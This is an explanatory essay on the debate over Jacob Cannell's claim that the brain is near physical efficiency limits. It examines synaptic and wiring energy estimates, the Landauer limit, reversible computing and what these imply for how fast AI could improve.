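### Does self-improvement need a new training run?

The bound covers only improvements that require training from scratch. In a comment on Cannell's post, Mishka described a different process, in which a company builds an AI as good at AI research as its own staff and runs many copies of it. Large training runs would be rare. The copies would mostly fine-tune existing models (train them a little further on selected data) and combine them into better systems, so each round of improvement would be quick.

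Cannell agreed with much of this but thought large training runs would still matter. He replied that GPUs can speed up the training of GPT models on existing text but speed up the models' own reasoning much less, so the models gather new experience slowly. He thought the models could add to their long-term knowledge only through large runs. Mishka answered that fine-tuning adds long-term knowledge too.

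Some evidence now supports Mishka's side. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, reports in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that a couple of GPU-days of fine-tuning can make a model with 32 billion parameters at least as good at fixing and writing code in a particular codebase as the model that generated its training data. That is a very small fraction of the compute needed to train a large model. But the gain is in one narrow skill, and the smaller model learned it from one that other people had already trained, so the result doesn't show that an AI could use fine-tuning to get far beyond the best existing systems.

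The bound also leaves open how much capability one level adds. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up. It is about three times larger and learns for about three times longer, which, with a few adjustments, gives it roughly ten times the training computation. He thinks this was enough to produce language. So by his account a single tenfold step separates people from other apes, and his bound would let an AI take such a step in 12 days.

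Cannell answers that the step from animal to human minds can't happen again. Language let brains share thoughts and build up culture, and he thinks this made human minds universal, in the way that a computer able to run any program is universal. No machine is more general than that, so he sees no further transition of the same kind for AI to make. A commenter asked why the post's arguments would not also show that humans could never have pulled far ahead of other animals. If animal brains are on the Pareto frontier too, the commenter wrote, being on it doesn't help much in predicting ability. This is a serious objection to the slack inference, because ape neurons are presumably about as efficient as ours. To answer it, Cannell has to rely on his theory of language and culture, which does not follow from the physics.

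### What Cannell does not claim

Cannell doesn't think AI will stop at human level. He calls AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks) "the closing chapter in human history". He says AIs could be immortal, keep learning indefinitely and, given enormous resources, run much faster than people. In 2022 he calculated that the world could support billions of human-level agents at 1 kilowatt each without a dramatic increase in its power supply. If each agent needed only 10 watts, it could support up to a trillion, and he expected the economy to grow at least a hundredfold.

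*Brain Efficiency* says that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware won't be able to think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. This compares two machines, so it sets no limit on how much faster than a person either could think.

He also accepts that a fully reversible computer could probably reach the millionfold energy saving he thinks ordinary computers can't, though he doesn't expect anyone to build a reversible one soon. In a comment during the same exchange, he forecast mostly smooth but transformative progress leading to a singularity around 2048. If AI does cause human extinction, he thinks it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people economically. He wrote that most people would die when they could no longer afford the technology that kept them alive.

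Cannell says he would find a sudden takeoff more plausible if he saw breakthroughs in decentralised training, many more chips available to rent, a faster Moore's law, or signs that human-level training needs less computation than he thought.

### Could people already be near the maximum?

Others had argued before Cannell that natural limits bound AI, though with less physics. In an essay on what he considered the myth of superhuman AI, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that every physical quantity known to science is finite, including temperature, space and speed, so intelligence should be too. (Physicists do not know whether space is finite.) He then asked "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

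Kelly also argued that only brain-like tissue could think in a very human way. In principle any general-purpose computer can run any computation, given unlimited time and memory, but real machines have neither, so two very different kinds of hardware won't do the same thinking equally well in real time. The more closely engineers copied brain tissue, he added, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead. Even if he is right, this limits only how efficiently a machine can think like a person. Kelly expected AIs to think differently and to exceed people in many ways, though never in everything at once.

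The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took up Kelly's point about trade-offs the same year in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective that he later updated. It draws on the "no free lunch" theorems, proved by David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that an algorithm that does better than average on one class of problems must do worse on others, taken over all possible problems. Hoel concedes that the theorems give every possible problem equal weight, however unlikely it is to come up, so he relies on a looser principle that adapting a brain to one task handicaps it at another. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that we can describe but evolution could never produce, one that tolerates heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas.

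One of Hoel's readers pointed out that the theorems don't stop people from being better than lizards at many kinds of problems. Designers face unavoidable trade-offs only once they reach the frontier of what is possible, and people might be far from it. The reader also argued that the existence of a limit doesn't rule out large improvements, since a machine can stay well below the speed of light and still be very fast by human standards. Hoel's argument depends on people being near the frontier, but Hoel gives little direct evidence that they are. Cannell later tried to establish this claim with physics.

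Kaura's blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to both Kelly and Hoel by looking at what limits human brains. A larger head would not fit through the birth canal of an animal that walks upright. Neurons in the cortex are already close to the size at which randomly opening ion channels would make them misfire, so evolution can't pack them much more tightly. Long connections between distant areas use a lot of energy, and in a much bigger brain the signals would arrive too late to be useful. These facts support Cannell's view that the human brain is near the frontier for a brain. But they are all constraints on living tissue, and a machine wouldn't face them in the same form.

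Kaura also challenged the idea that mental abilities compete, since people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others. A program that did face such a trade-off could switch between ways of working to suit the task. In a later note, Hoel acknowledged that single AI agents had become good at many tasks and said he now expected human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but he still thought true superintelligence was impossible.

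### Hotz and Dettmers on physical limits

The brain's distance from the Landauer limit came up again in August 2023, when the engineer and entrepreneur George Hotz debated Yudkowsky on YouTube. Hotz estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and is about a factor of ten from the limit. A reader of *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate* objected that it is about a factor of 10,000 away.

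They disagree about how many bits each operation erases. A 20-watt brain performing 10¹⁶ operations per second uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, about 700,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. The reader's figure implies about 70 erased bits per operation, which is reasonable for digital arithmetic, while Hotz's implies about 70,000. That is close to the number of charge carriers that Cannell assigns to one high-precision synaptic operation, so Hotz's claim holds only if each carrier counts roughly as a separate bit, a way of counting that Cannell's critics disputed.

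Another reader thought Yudkowsky won the point because nerve signals travel at about the speed of sound and electrical ones far faster. The reader who had objected to Hotz's figure answered that the Landauer limit concerns energy, not speed. Slow signals therefore don't show that the brain is far from that limit.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers also argued from physics, examining claims about AGI and superintelligence in light of "the physical reality of computation", which he thought most discussions ignored. His doubts about hardware came partly from his own work on quantization, which reduces the memory and computation neural networks need by storing their numbers in fewer bits. He gave up that research in 2024, partly because he thought it and other work on efficiency had reached diminishing returns.

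Jeff Brower, a reader of Dettmers, accepted that machines were far behind the brain physically but expected AGI anyway. He said that the brain runs on 40 watts, occupies 1,400 cubic centimetres and sends signals at only metres per second. (Forty watts is at least double the usual estimates.) Cannell treats the brain's lead over machines as a reason to think that little improvement beyond the brain is possible. Brower's comparison also shows how much machines could improve before they match the brain, since the brain proves that a device of that size and power can do the same work.

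## How much energy does one synaptic event need?

Hotz and the reader who corrected him agreed about how much energy the brain uses, but they disagreed about how little would be enough, as do Cannell and his critics. Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 600,000 electronvolts on each synaptic event, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and that a practical device would need about 6,000 electronvolts to do the same work. A LessWrong writer known as DaemonicSigil put the physical minimum below a third of one electronvolt.

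### How Cannell gets 6,000 electronvolts

The calculation in *Brain Efficiency* starts with a single charged particle, such as an ion. Neurons operate at about 70 millivolts, so an ion that crosses the membrane gives up about 0.07 electronvolts. At that energy, heat pushes at least 6% of ions the wrong way. Cannell allows 0.1 electronvolts per particle and accepts the errors. A bit carried by one particle would need about 1 electronvolt to be reliable, but a neuron can use unreliable, low-energy particles if it uses many of them.

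He then asks what the particles do. In an artificial neural network, a connection multiplies the signal it receives by a stored number, called its weight, and adds the result to a running total. Cannell thinks a synapse does the equivalent of one such multiplication per spike, or at most a handful. A single spike is all or nothing, but several spikes can convey a graded value through their timing. The synapse represents the product in analogue form, as the amount of charge that flows into the receiving neuron.

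The precision of that answer depends on how many particles carry it. If each of N particles has a chance α of going astray, the number that arrive varies at random from one event to the next. Cannell takes the information that N particles could carry without noise, which is log₂ N bits, and subtracts the entropy of the noise:

bits ≈ log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe · N · α(1 − α))

When α is 0.06, the factor 2πe · α(1 − α) is very close to 1, so the formula reduces to half of log₂ N, and the number of particles is 4 raised to the number of bits. Eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 levels, take 4⁸ or 65,536 particles, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, 65,536 particles use about 6,500 electronvolts, which his critics round to 6,000.

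At 10¹⁴ events per second, the total is about 0.1 watts. Cannell thinks the true rate could be as high as 10¹⁵, which would make it 1 watt. He expects the brain's wiring to need a similar amount, so he concludes that a 10-watt brain is within about a factor of ten of the minimum. The synapses alone support that conclusion only at the higher rate, since at 10¹⁴ events per second, 10 watts is about a hundred times what they need.

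The result also depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits, because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles. A 5-bit synapse would need 1,024 particles and about 100 electronvolts. Cannell's reasons for choosing 8 bits do not rule out 5. He cites research showing that neural networks need around 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and measurements that put the average synapse in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, at around 5 bits. His remaining reason, that 8 bits is about where digital multipliers start to beat analogue ones, does not show how precise synapses are.

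He accepts that most synapses fall well short of 8 bits and that some have only 1. A typical synapse could then need several orders of magnitude less energy. He replies that the minority of precise synapses dominates the average. But if one synapse in ten had 8 bits and the others needed almost nothing, the average would fall to about 650 electronvolts, and the brain would be a thousand times above the minimum.

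Even good measurements of synapses may capture the wrong kind of precision. The Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* reports that researchers found unexpected precision in the size and shape of synapses, though one of them, Harris, said it was an open question whether synapses in other brain regions follow similar rules. Precision in size shows how finely a synapse can store a weight, but not how accurately it multiplies by that weight when a spike arrives.

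By the estimates Cannell cites in support, a typical synaptic event sends about as many ions across the receiving membrane as his formula requires, roughly ten times the number of transmitter molecules that set them moving. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because his formula assumes that the particles succeed or fail independently. Transmitter molecules leave the sending neuron in packets of thousands, and a typical event releases only a few packets. If a packet is not released, all of its molecules are missing together. The randomness of one event therefore depends largely on the number of packets, and a few packets can represent only a few levels. A synapse may reach higher precision by averaging over many spikes, but then each event does less than an 8-bit multiplication.

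### Must a reliable bit waste its energy?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, April 2023) disputes the first step of this calculation. A bit may need 1 electronvolt to hold it steady against heat, but a machine does not have to lose that electronvolt when it erases the bit. The minimum loss is the Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts, however reliable the bit is.

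A bit stored as a particle in one of two hollows, with a hump between them, shows how this is possible. To reset the bit to the left-hand hollow, a machine can slowly flatten the hump, tip the floor to the left until the particle has almost certainly rolled there, raise the hump again and level the floor. The hump can be as high as the designer likes, because the machine recovers nearly all the energy it uses to raise the hump and tip the floor. The more slowly the machine works, the closer the heat it gives off comes to the Landauer limit. The chance of error depends on how far it tips the floor.

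Cannell replied that DaemonicSigil had looked at only one of his four sources, and that any conventional computer does lose the whole energy of the bit. He added that a machine can reach the Landauer limit only if it takes almost unlimited time and accepts a 50 per cent error rate. He is right about the time, but the 50 per cent error rate applies to a bit whose energy barrier is only as high as the Landauer limit. A bit with a high barrier can be very reliable and still take little energy to erase.

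His four sources each support part of what he says. In the earliest, *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer called his limit a minimum and said his reasoning did not guarantee that it could be reached. He listed three sources of error: the machine may not allow enough time for a bit to switch, a stored bit may decay, and heat may leave a bit in its old state however long the machine waits. Cannell quoted the passage about the third, but Landauer went on to show that one of the other two always outweighs it.

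Landauer's paper does contain better support for Cannell. In one of its models, a machine switches a bit by lowering one hollow so that the particle falls in, and all the energy of the fall is lost. By Landauer's formula, a bit that has to last through 10¹⁷ switching operations loses about 2 electronvolts each time, far more than the simple limit. But Landauer warned that this relation between speed and heat was "true only for a special model". He also noted that a signal's need to stand out from noise "does not make it clear that the signal energy must actually be dissipated".

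The clearest support comes from Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*. They modelled a switch as an electron in one of two wells and concluded that a practical switch needs a barrier much higher than the Landauer figure, or false bits and leakage would overwhelm the chip. Very thin barriers must be even higher, because electrons can tunnel through them. Cooling the chip does not help, since the refrigerator uses more energy than the switches save. However, the paper is explicitly about irreversible computing. They say that the energy turns into heat if the process is irreversible, but they do not try to show that the process must be irreversible.

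The fourth source, *Science and Engineering Beyond Moore's Law* (Cavin, Lugli and Zhirnov, 2012), describes how electronic switches a few nanometres across leak badly even when off. Cannell cites it for a minimum of about 1 electronvolt per bit. When a reader asked where the paper gives that figure, the discussion ended with 0.5 electronvolts for wiring and 1.7 for memory, both close enough to 1 not to affect his argument.

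The engineer Michael Frank, whose paper DaemonicSigil had checked, supports each side on a different point. In *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005), he agrees with Cannell that signals need high energy. A bit with an error rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ needs 2.38 electronvolts, and Frank did not expect practical bits ever to fall much below 1 electronvolt. Error-correcting codes don't get round this, because the extra bits would take at least as much energy. But in the next section he says that all this depends on throwing the signal energy away, and that there is no fundamental reason to do so.

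In Frank's example, a circuit clears a wire that holds a known voltage by connecting it to a second line at the same voltage and slowly lowering both to zero. The energy lost is Q²R/t, where Q is the charge, R the resistance and t the time taken, so taking twice as long halves the loss. If the circuit naturally settles in a nanosecond and takes a millisecond to clear the wire, it loses about two millionths of the signal's energy. A millisecond is about how long a spike lasts. Cannell's point about time is therefore serious for a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second, but much less so for a machine that runs at the speed of a brain. Leakage limits how slowly the circuit can run, since a bit that leaks while the circuit waits also loses energy.

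The minimum energy therefore depends on how the machine switches. Gammaitoni, Chiuchiú and colleagues (2014), in *Fundamental energy limits in the physics of small-scale binary switches*, reached that conclusion for switches generally and tested it by simulating a tiny magnetic one. Frank had already listed three limits in his January 2005 slides, *The Future of Computing*. A machine that discards its signal energy needs about 100 kT per bit, or 2.6 electronvolts. One that recovers its signal energy but still erases bits needs about 0.7 kT per erasure. For a fully reversible machine, he wrote "No limit" with a question mark.

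Much of the argument between Cannell and DaemonicSigil went wrong because they used only two of these categories. Cannell thought the claim that erasure can dissipate little energy was about exotic reversible computers. But a machine can erase bits in the ordinary logical sense and still recover most of the energy that held them. The second law of thermodynamics allows such a machine, though it is hard to build.

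### What does an 8-bit multiplication need?

DaemonicSigil's second objection was that nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply by counting particles. A digital machine could store each number as 8 binary digits. After computing the product, it could discard the two inputs, which would erase at most 16 bits. At 0.02 electronvolts per bit, that is 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of 6,000.

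Cannell called this nonsense because DaemonicSigil had not considered a real design for a multiplier or its wires. This is a good engineering reply. The figure of 0.32 assumes that the machine's internal logic is fully reversible and erases nothing on the way to the product. A standard 8-bit multiplier has roughly 300 logic gates, and most of them lose about one bit whenever they act on new data. Even if such a circuit recovered all its signal energy, it would give off around 5 electronvolts. If it discarded its signal energy, at 1 electronvolt per signal, it would use about 300 electronvolts, not counting the wires.

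DaemonicSigil also considered whether the brain might need the randomness of its synapses. Even if it does, the minimum energy would not rise, because a machine that takes in a random bit from its surroundings can, in principle, absorb heat, whereas erasing a bit releases heat.

Cannell reaches a high minimum in a different way, by assigning the synapse more tasks. In comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 LessWrong thread, he wrote that a synapse stores a weight, decodes the timing of spikes, multiplies, and adjusts the weight so that the brain learns. Learning needs the most precision, because a weight has to accumulate many small, noisy corrections without losing them. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do all this. Each transistor would use at least 1 electronvolt, or 10 with its wiring, which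 comes to between 100,000 and a million electronvolts per event.

The top of this range is more than a synapse uses, so it can't be a minimum for synapses. It is better evidence that a digital copy of a synapse would be a poor design. The range also means that Cannell's two methods, both meant to describe efficient conventional hardware, differ by a factor of at least 15 and perhaps 150.

### Yudkowsky's ions

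Yudkowsky, who said he had only skimmed the essay, thought its conclusion must be wrong whatever the calculations were. A spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules, which the cell then has to pump back, in addition to the thousands of ions he had pointed to in 2021. Each of these steps is irreversible. He could not see how such a system could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit. Using 100,000 times the energy needed to erase one bit for an analogue multiplication struck him as "physical nonsense that fails a basic sanity check".

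Cannell answered with his list of what a synapse does. Yudkowsky replied that nothing on the list explained why the brain needs ten thousand molecules to do those things. Another reader then asked whether Cannell meant that the exact number of molecules carries information, so that each additional ion does useful work. Cannell did not answer directly and returned to the comparison with neural networks.

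In an analogue signal, every particle counts the same, like a mark in a tally. If each mark is unreliable, a tally of 65,536 marks can represent only about 256 distinguishable values. Removing nine-tenths of the marks loses nearly 2 bits of precision, so in this sense the ions are not redundant. In binary notation, however, each digit counts twice as much as the one after it, so 8 digits are enough for the same 256 values. Cannell is therefore right that an analogue signal this precise needs thousands of particles, but Yudkowsky is right that physics does not require the signal to be analogue.

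Multiplying binary numbers takes hundreds of gates, so at low precision a tally can use less energy. Yudkowsky cited an *IEEE Spectrum* article for the claim that analogue circuits use a hundredth of the energy of digital ones for this kind of arithmetic, and offered it as proof that graphics chips are far from any limit. Cannell agreed with the figure, and said he had never claimed otherwise in his essay about the way chips run neural networks. A chip uses about 10⁻¹¹ joules to fetch one 8-bit number from its main memory, so 10¹⁴ fetches per second would take about a kilowatt. Yudkowsky accepted that he had misread this part of the essay.

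### Is a noisy synapse really multiplying?

Other readers of the thread doubted that the multiplication was a fair description. One pointed out that simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10¹⁵ calculations per second, but the gas does not perform those calculations, and nobody would call it an efficient computer. Likewise, an analogue multiplier may be the best model of a synapse even if we can't infer from it how much useful computing the synapse does. The reader expected that one could remove many neurons from a brain without changing what it computes, as researchers can prune an artificial network.

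Cannell replied that the same is true of a student's first experiment on a graphics chip. Most of the experiment's multiplications may be useless, including some by zero, but engineers still rate the chip by how many it can do, because the waste comes from the software.

This is a reasonable way to rate hardware, and the comparison with a gas goes too far, since synapses affect what a brain learns and does, while one gas molecule more or less makes no difference. But the reply limits what the efficiency claim can support. Unlike a synapse, a chip can multiply any two numbers its user supplies. If Cannell counts every synaptic event as a full multiplication, however noisy or unnecessary, he can show that the brain's parts are efficient as synapses, but not that thinking needs so many synaptic events.

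An engineer who works on AI chips argued that if random errors leave a synapse with only 4 good bits, a digital system with slightly more precision and fewer duplicate connections might do much better on the same power. Cannell answered that the chip industry was also moving towards low precision, from 32 bits to 16 and then 8, and would probably end up at about 4. That suggests low precision is a good choice for neural networks, but it does not help his estimate, because at 4 bits his formula gives 256 particles and about 26 electronvolts, which puts the brain some 24,000 times above the minimum.

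### One numerator, many denominators

All these positions share the figure of about 620,000 electronvolts per synaptic event, given 10 watts and 10¹⁴ events per second. The distance to the limit is this figure divided by the assumed minimum energy per event.

| What the minimum covers | Minimum per event (eV) | The brain's distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| A digital circuit that stores, multiplies and learns, with its wiring | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 times above to below it |
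| An 8-bit analogue multiplication | 6,000 | 100 times |
| A 5-bit analogue multiplication | 100 | 6,000 times |
| An 8-bit digital multiplication that recovers signal energy but erases a bit at each gate | 5 | 100,000 times |
| An 8-bit digital multiplication that discards only its inputs | 0.32 | 2 million times |
| The erasure of one bit | 0.018 | 35 million times |

The choice of minimum changes the result by a factor of more than fifty million. Uncertainty about the brain changes it much less. Assuming 20 watts instead of 10 doubles every figure in the last column, and assuming 10¹⁵ events per second divides each by ten.

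Yudkowsky's factor of half a million, multiplied by the one-bit limit, gives about 9,000 electronvolts, so he must have taken the brain to spend that much on an operation. Cannell's minimum for a synaptic event is 6,500 electronvolts. Yudkowsky therefore sees enormous waste in an amount of energy that Cannell considers close to the minimum.

Published estimates put the brain anywhere from 1.26 times to eleven orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. They differ for the same reason, and also because they count different numbers of operations. The paper behind the lower figure allows only about 2.4 electronvolts per operation, far less than Cannell does. If it had used his 10¹⁴ operations per second, it would have put the brain more than 250,000 times above the limit, if all 10 watts count. Sandberg's higher figure does not account for the thousands of synapses that each spike reaches.

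Which row is most relevant depends on the purpose. The last two show how much room physics leaves for improvement, which matters for what a civilisation with very advanced technology could eventually build. The analogue rows describe a machine that, like a brain, dissipates its signals and represents numbers as amounts of charge. For forecasting the next generation or two of AI hardware, the analogue rows are more informative than the Landauer limit, but they support a gap of a factor of hundreds or thousands at least as well as a factor of ten.

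### "Limits for conventional computation"

DaemonicSigil's broader complaint was about the word "thermodynamic". The laws of thermodynamics have held up through several revolutions in physics, so a claim based on them sounds close to certain. If the brain turned out to be the most efficient computer anyone could build, it would be because engineering limits were much tighter than thermodynamic ones.

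A reader made the same complaint to Cannell more gently. When Cannell wrote that the brain was near the thermodynamic limits for computation, the reader said, he seemed to mean that it was near them unless someone makes progress on reversible computing, which looks very hard and may be impossible. The reader found the claim much less impressive with that qualification. Cannell thought this was fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation", which was what he nearly always meant.

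The reader added that the argument against Yudkowsky needed the stronger claim. Cannell disagreed, comparing Yudkowsky to someone who predicts that a particular bomb test will set the atmosphere on fire. One can refute that prediction by showing that this test won't, without having to show that no bomb ever could. The comparison is fair for an AI that rewrites its own code on graphics chips and is supposed to become vastly more capable within days. It fails if the AI has years to develop new hardware, which several of Cannell's critics were worried about.

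He also argued that Yudkowsky must have been talking about conventional computers, because the ions Yudkowsky complained of add up along the length of each axon and dendrite, and wire length would not matter in a reversible machine. This doesn't follow, because someone who thinks the brain falls short of a reversible computer would also point to the ions to explain the brain's energy use. The figure of half a million comes from dividing by the Landauer limit for a single bit, which no conventional device can approach.

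The prize organiser sided with Cannell on DaemonicSigil's post. In the organiser's view, the post had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might beat the limits, even though Cannell's original essay had clearly excluded such machines. The essay does exclude them, but it doesn't repeat this each time it uses the word "thermodynamic". Cannell said that doing so would be tedious.

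### How close are energy-recovering chips?

The middle rows of the table would matter more if engineers could build the machines they describe. In 2005, Frank wrote that reversible computing had not become a product because it was much harder to engineer than most computer scientists imagined, and because conventional chips were still improving so quickly that companies did not need it. Some designers already built circuits that returned part of each signal's energy to the power supply, much as a hybrid car recovers energy when it brakes, but the usual techniques did not come very close to recovering all of it.

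Frank expected the second reason to disappear soon. Logic signals then used about 10,000 electronvolts, and his slides suggested that chips might reach the 100 kT limit within 8 to 15 years. Chips have fallen well short of that limit. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the typical minimum signal energy levels off around 2030 at about 0.2 femtojoules, or 1,250 electronvolts, which is nearly 500 times the 100 kT limit. (CMOS is the standard way of making chips from transistors.)

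This projection supports Cannell in one way. At 1,250 electronvolts per signal, the energy of one synaptic event is enough for about 500 signals. A single 8-bit multiplier would use 300 if each of its gates switched once, and the chip would still have to fetch the numbers and update the weight. A synapse therefore compares well with the best conventional silicon the industry foresees. But the figure also shows that a practical limit can be far from a physical one. The energy use of conventional transistors is levelling off because of leakage and the number of electrons they need, and a different kind of switch might not have the same problem.

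Cannell doubts that energy-recovering machines will fill the gap soon. Each gate in an ordinary chip removes noise by discarding its degraded signal and producing a clean one. Landauer made the same point in 1961, when he attributed the lost energy to "erasing the unnecessary details of the computer's past history". A reversible machine keeps that history, so errors build up until it spends energy to remove them. Superconducting and optical circuits lose little energy but are large. Cannell expects an advanced reversible computer to be bigger than a brain and so sensitive to heat and cosmic rays that it might work well only away from the Earth.

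Frank was more hopeful about the physics. Vibrating crystals and spinning quantum particles pass through billions of distinct states while losing almost no energy, and he saw no fundamental reason why engineers could not make such a system carry out a calculation. Neither he nor Cannell could say how long that would take. In 2023, Cannell described the field as Frank and some graduate students, with nearly all other funding for unconventional computing going to quantum computers. He noted that the last millionfold gain in chip efficiency, from Intel's 286 processor to Nvidia's RTX 4090, had taken forty years and the effort of a whole civilisation. He expected many brain-like AIs to exist well before anyone had a reversible computer that could run them.

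## Does moving a bit along a wire have a minimum energy cost?

Cannell's case that a 10-watt brain runs close to the limit rests on wiring, which engineers call interconnect, as well as synapses. Axons and dendrites fill most of the brain, metal wires fill most of a modern chip, and sending signals along those wires may take more than half of the chip's power. Cannell's 2022 essay gives the example of a GPU simulating a network the size of the brain. The GPU's main memory sits about 3 centimetres from its processors, so reading 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic weights once takes about 3,000 joules, and reading them 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. In a brain, only the neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

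### A wire as a row of tiles

Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long. Each tile takes a bit from the tile before it, copies it to the tile after it, and loses the energy of one reliable bit, between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. He chose 1 nanometre because it is roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy, which he treats as the smallest element that can hold a bit. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so moving one bit a millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules. (A femtojoule, or fJ, is 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 6,200 electronvolts.)

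The brain has about a billion metres of axon and dendrite. Cannell assumes that each stretch carries 10 bits per second. At 1 electronvolt per tile, this takes roughly 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable. Ten bits per second is a high estimate, because a neuron that fires once every two seconds, the average he uses for synapses, can send at most about 6 bits per second, even if the receiving cell could time every spike to the millisecond.

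The tile model was persuasive because it agreed with other figures for both energy and capacitance. Published figures for real chip wires also fall between about 10 and 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, and Cannell says he usually made his predictions before looking up the measurements. Capacitance is the charge a wire holds per volt, and one electron per volt on every 1.23-nanometre tile gives 130 picofarads per metre. Another commenter had also arrived at 130 by a conventional method, comparing a chip wire with an ideal coaxial cable (a wire running down the middle of a metal tube). Cannell thought there was practically no chance that this was a coincidence.

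### The prize contest

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired Cannell's essay and wondered why so few people had discussed it, posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* on LessWrong. He said he would reward entries that engaged seriously with the essay's technical claims and moved the debate forward, without deciding who was right. Arguments about AI takeoff would not count.

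More than a hundred comments followed, and the longest exchanges were about wires. In July, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named four winners: Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Steven Byrnes. Each received $150, and Cannell helped pay for the prizes. DaemonicSigil won for a second, longer post, which argued in more detail that bits can be erased reliably with little energy. The other three won for their part in the argument about wires.

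Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but the contest made him much more sceptical. He now thought the tile model "seems likely invalid" and wanted Cannell to spell out the claims and submit them to peer review. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. The prizes are not evidence against the tile model, because he had promised not to judge who was right.

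### One bit or a million?

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing a bit. It applies to a tile that copies a new bit over an old one, but moving a bit along a wire erases nothing. Byrnes (2023), a physicist by training, made this argument in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. His deliberately silly example was the digital information stored on Earth, all of which travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy.

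Cannell agreed that a wire could in theory move bits without erasing anything. He thought such a wire would fail in practice because noise from heat builds up at every step unless something erases it, and that brains and chips therefore spend energy copying bits instead. He made the same argument about noise against reversible computers, citing mathematical work by Siamak Taati showing that reversible machines exposed to noise quickly lose the information they hold.

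He also argued by repeatedly halving the wire, but this argument wrongly assumes that each half must use up its own electronvolt. A wire must deliver about 1 electronvolt to the device at its far end for the bit to be reliable. He reasoned that the first half is itself a wire that must deliver a reliable bit to the second half, so the whole wire needs 2 electronvolts. Halving again gives 4, and so on down to the single tile. The first half does have to pass on 1 electronvolt, but that same energy can then travel through the second half, less whatever is lost to resistance.

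Byrnes's main objection was that neighbouring sections of a short wire do not hold separate bits. Suppose the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises from zero to its full value over a tenth of a nanosecond. In that time a signal can travel more than a centimetre, over a hundred times the length of the wire, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring nanometres never hold different values, so no tile has an old bit to overwrite. Byrnes compared Cannell's picture to treating every atom in one plate of a memory cell as a separate bit, and then counting the energy of billions of copying operations each time the cell changes.

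The noise argument fails for the same reason. Heat gives a wire that changes voltage as one piece an average energy of half of kT, about 0.013 electronvolts, whether the wire is a micrometre or a millimetre long. Cannell is right that a reliable bit needs around 1 electronvolt to stand out against this noise, but the wire needs that energy only once for its whole length, and he counts it a million times per millimetre.

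Byrnes worked through the example of a tiny coaxial cable with a vacuum between the inner wire and the tube. Signalling with 10 millivolts takes 0.0012 fJ per millimetre, some 60,000 times less than the roughly 80 fJ that Cannell's model gave for such a wire. Cannell answered that a bit at 10 millivolts would need about a hundred electrons to carry 1 electronvolt, and he doubted that a nanoscale wire could use so many. But the cable in the example carries 7.5 electronvolts per millimetre by moving about 1,500 electrons, which is only one or two per micrometre, and a cubic nanometre of copper contains 90 free electrons.

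Cannell's source for his tiles was the 2012 paper by Cavin, Lugli and Zhirnov. He repeatedly asked his critics whether they thought it was wrong, and they did not. According to a commenter on Byrnes's post, that line of work uses tiles to estimate the energy of a chip packed as densely as physics allows, with single-electron switches and wires only a few tiles long. One switch has to feed about four others, so it needs enough electrons spread along the wire for each of the four to have a good chance of detecting one. The energy this takes happens to be close to the energy of one switch per tile. For long wires, the commenter added, the researchers use the ordinary capacitance formula, as Byrnes does.

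### A hundred metres of cable

Cannell predicted that no ordinary wire at room temperature could use less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre (2 fJ per bit per millimetre), and said that one measured counterexample would change his mind. This threshold is well below his figure for chip wires because he allowed for elaborate error correction at each end of a cable.

Byrnes suggested testing a 30-metre Ethernet cable carrying 40 billion bits per second. By Cannell's limit, the cable would have to give off at least 2.4 watts, enough to notice without special equipment. Byrnes calculated that the signals entering the cable carry only about 0.05 watts in total, so it could not give off more than that. According to Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work*, a 1-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a 100-ohm line. At that power, the four pairs of wires in an Ethernet cable would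 carry 0.04 watts in total, close to Byrnes's figure.

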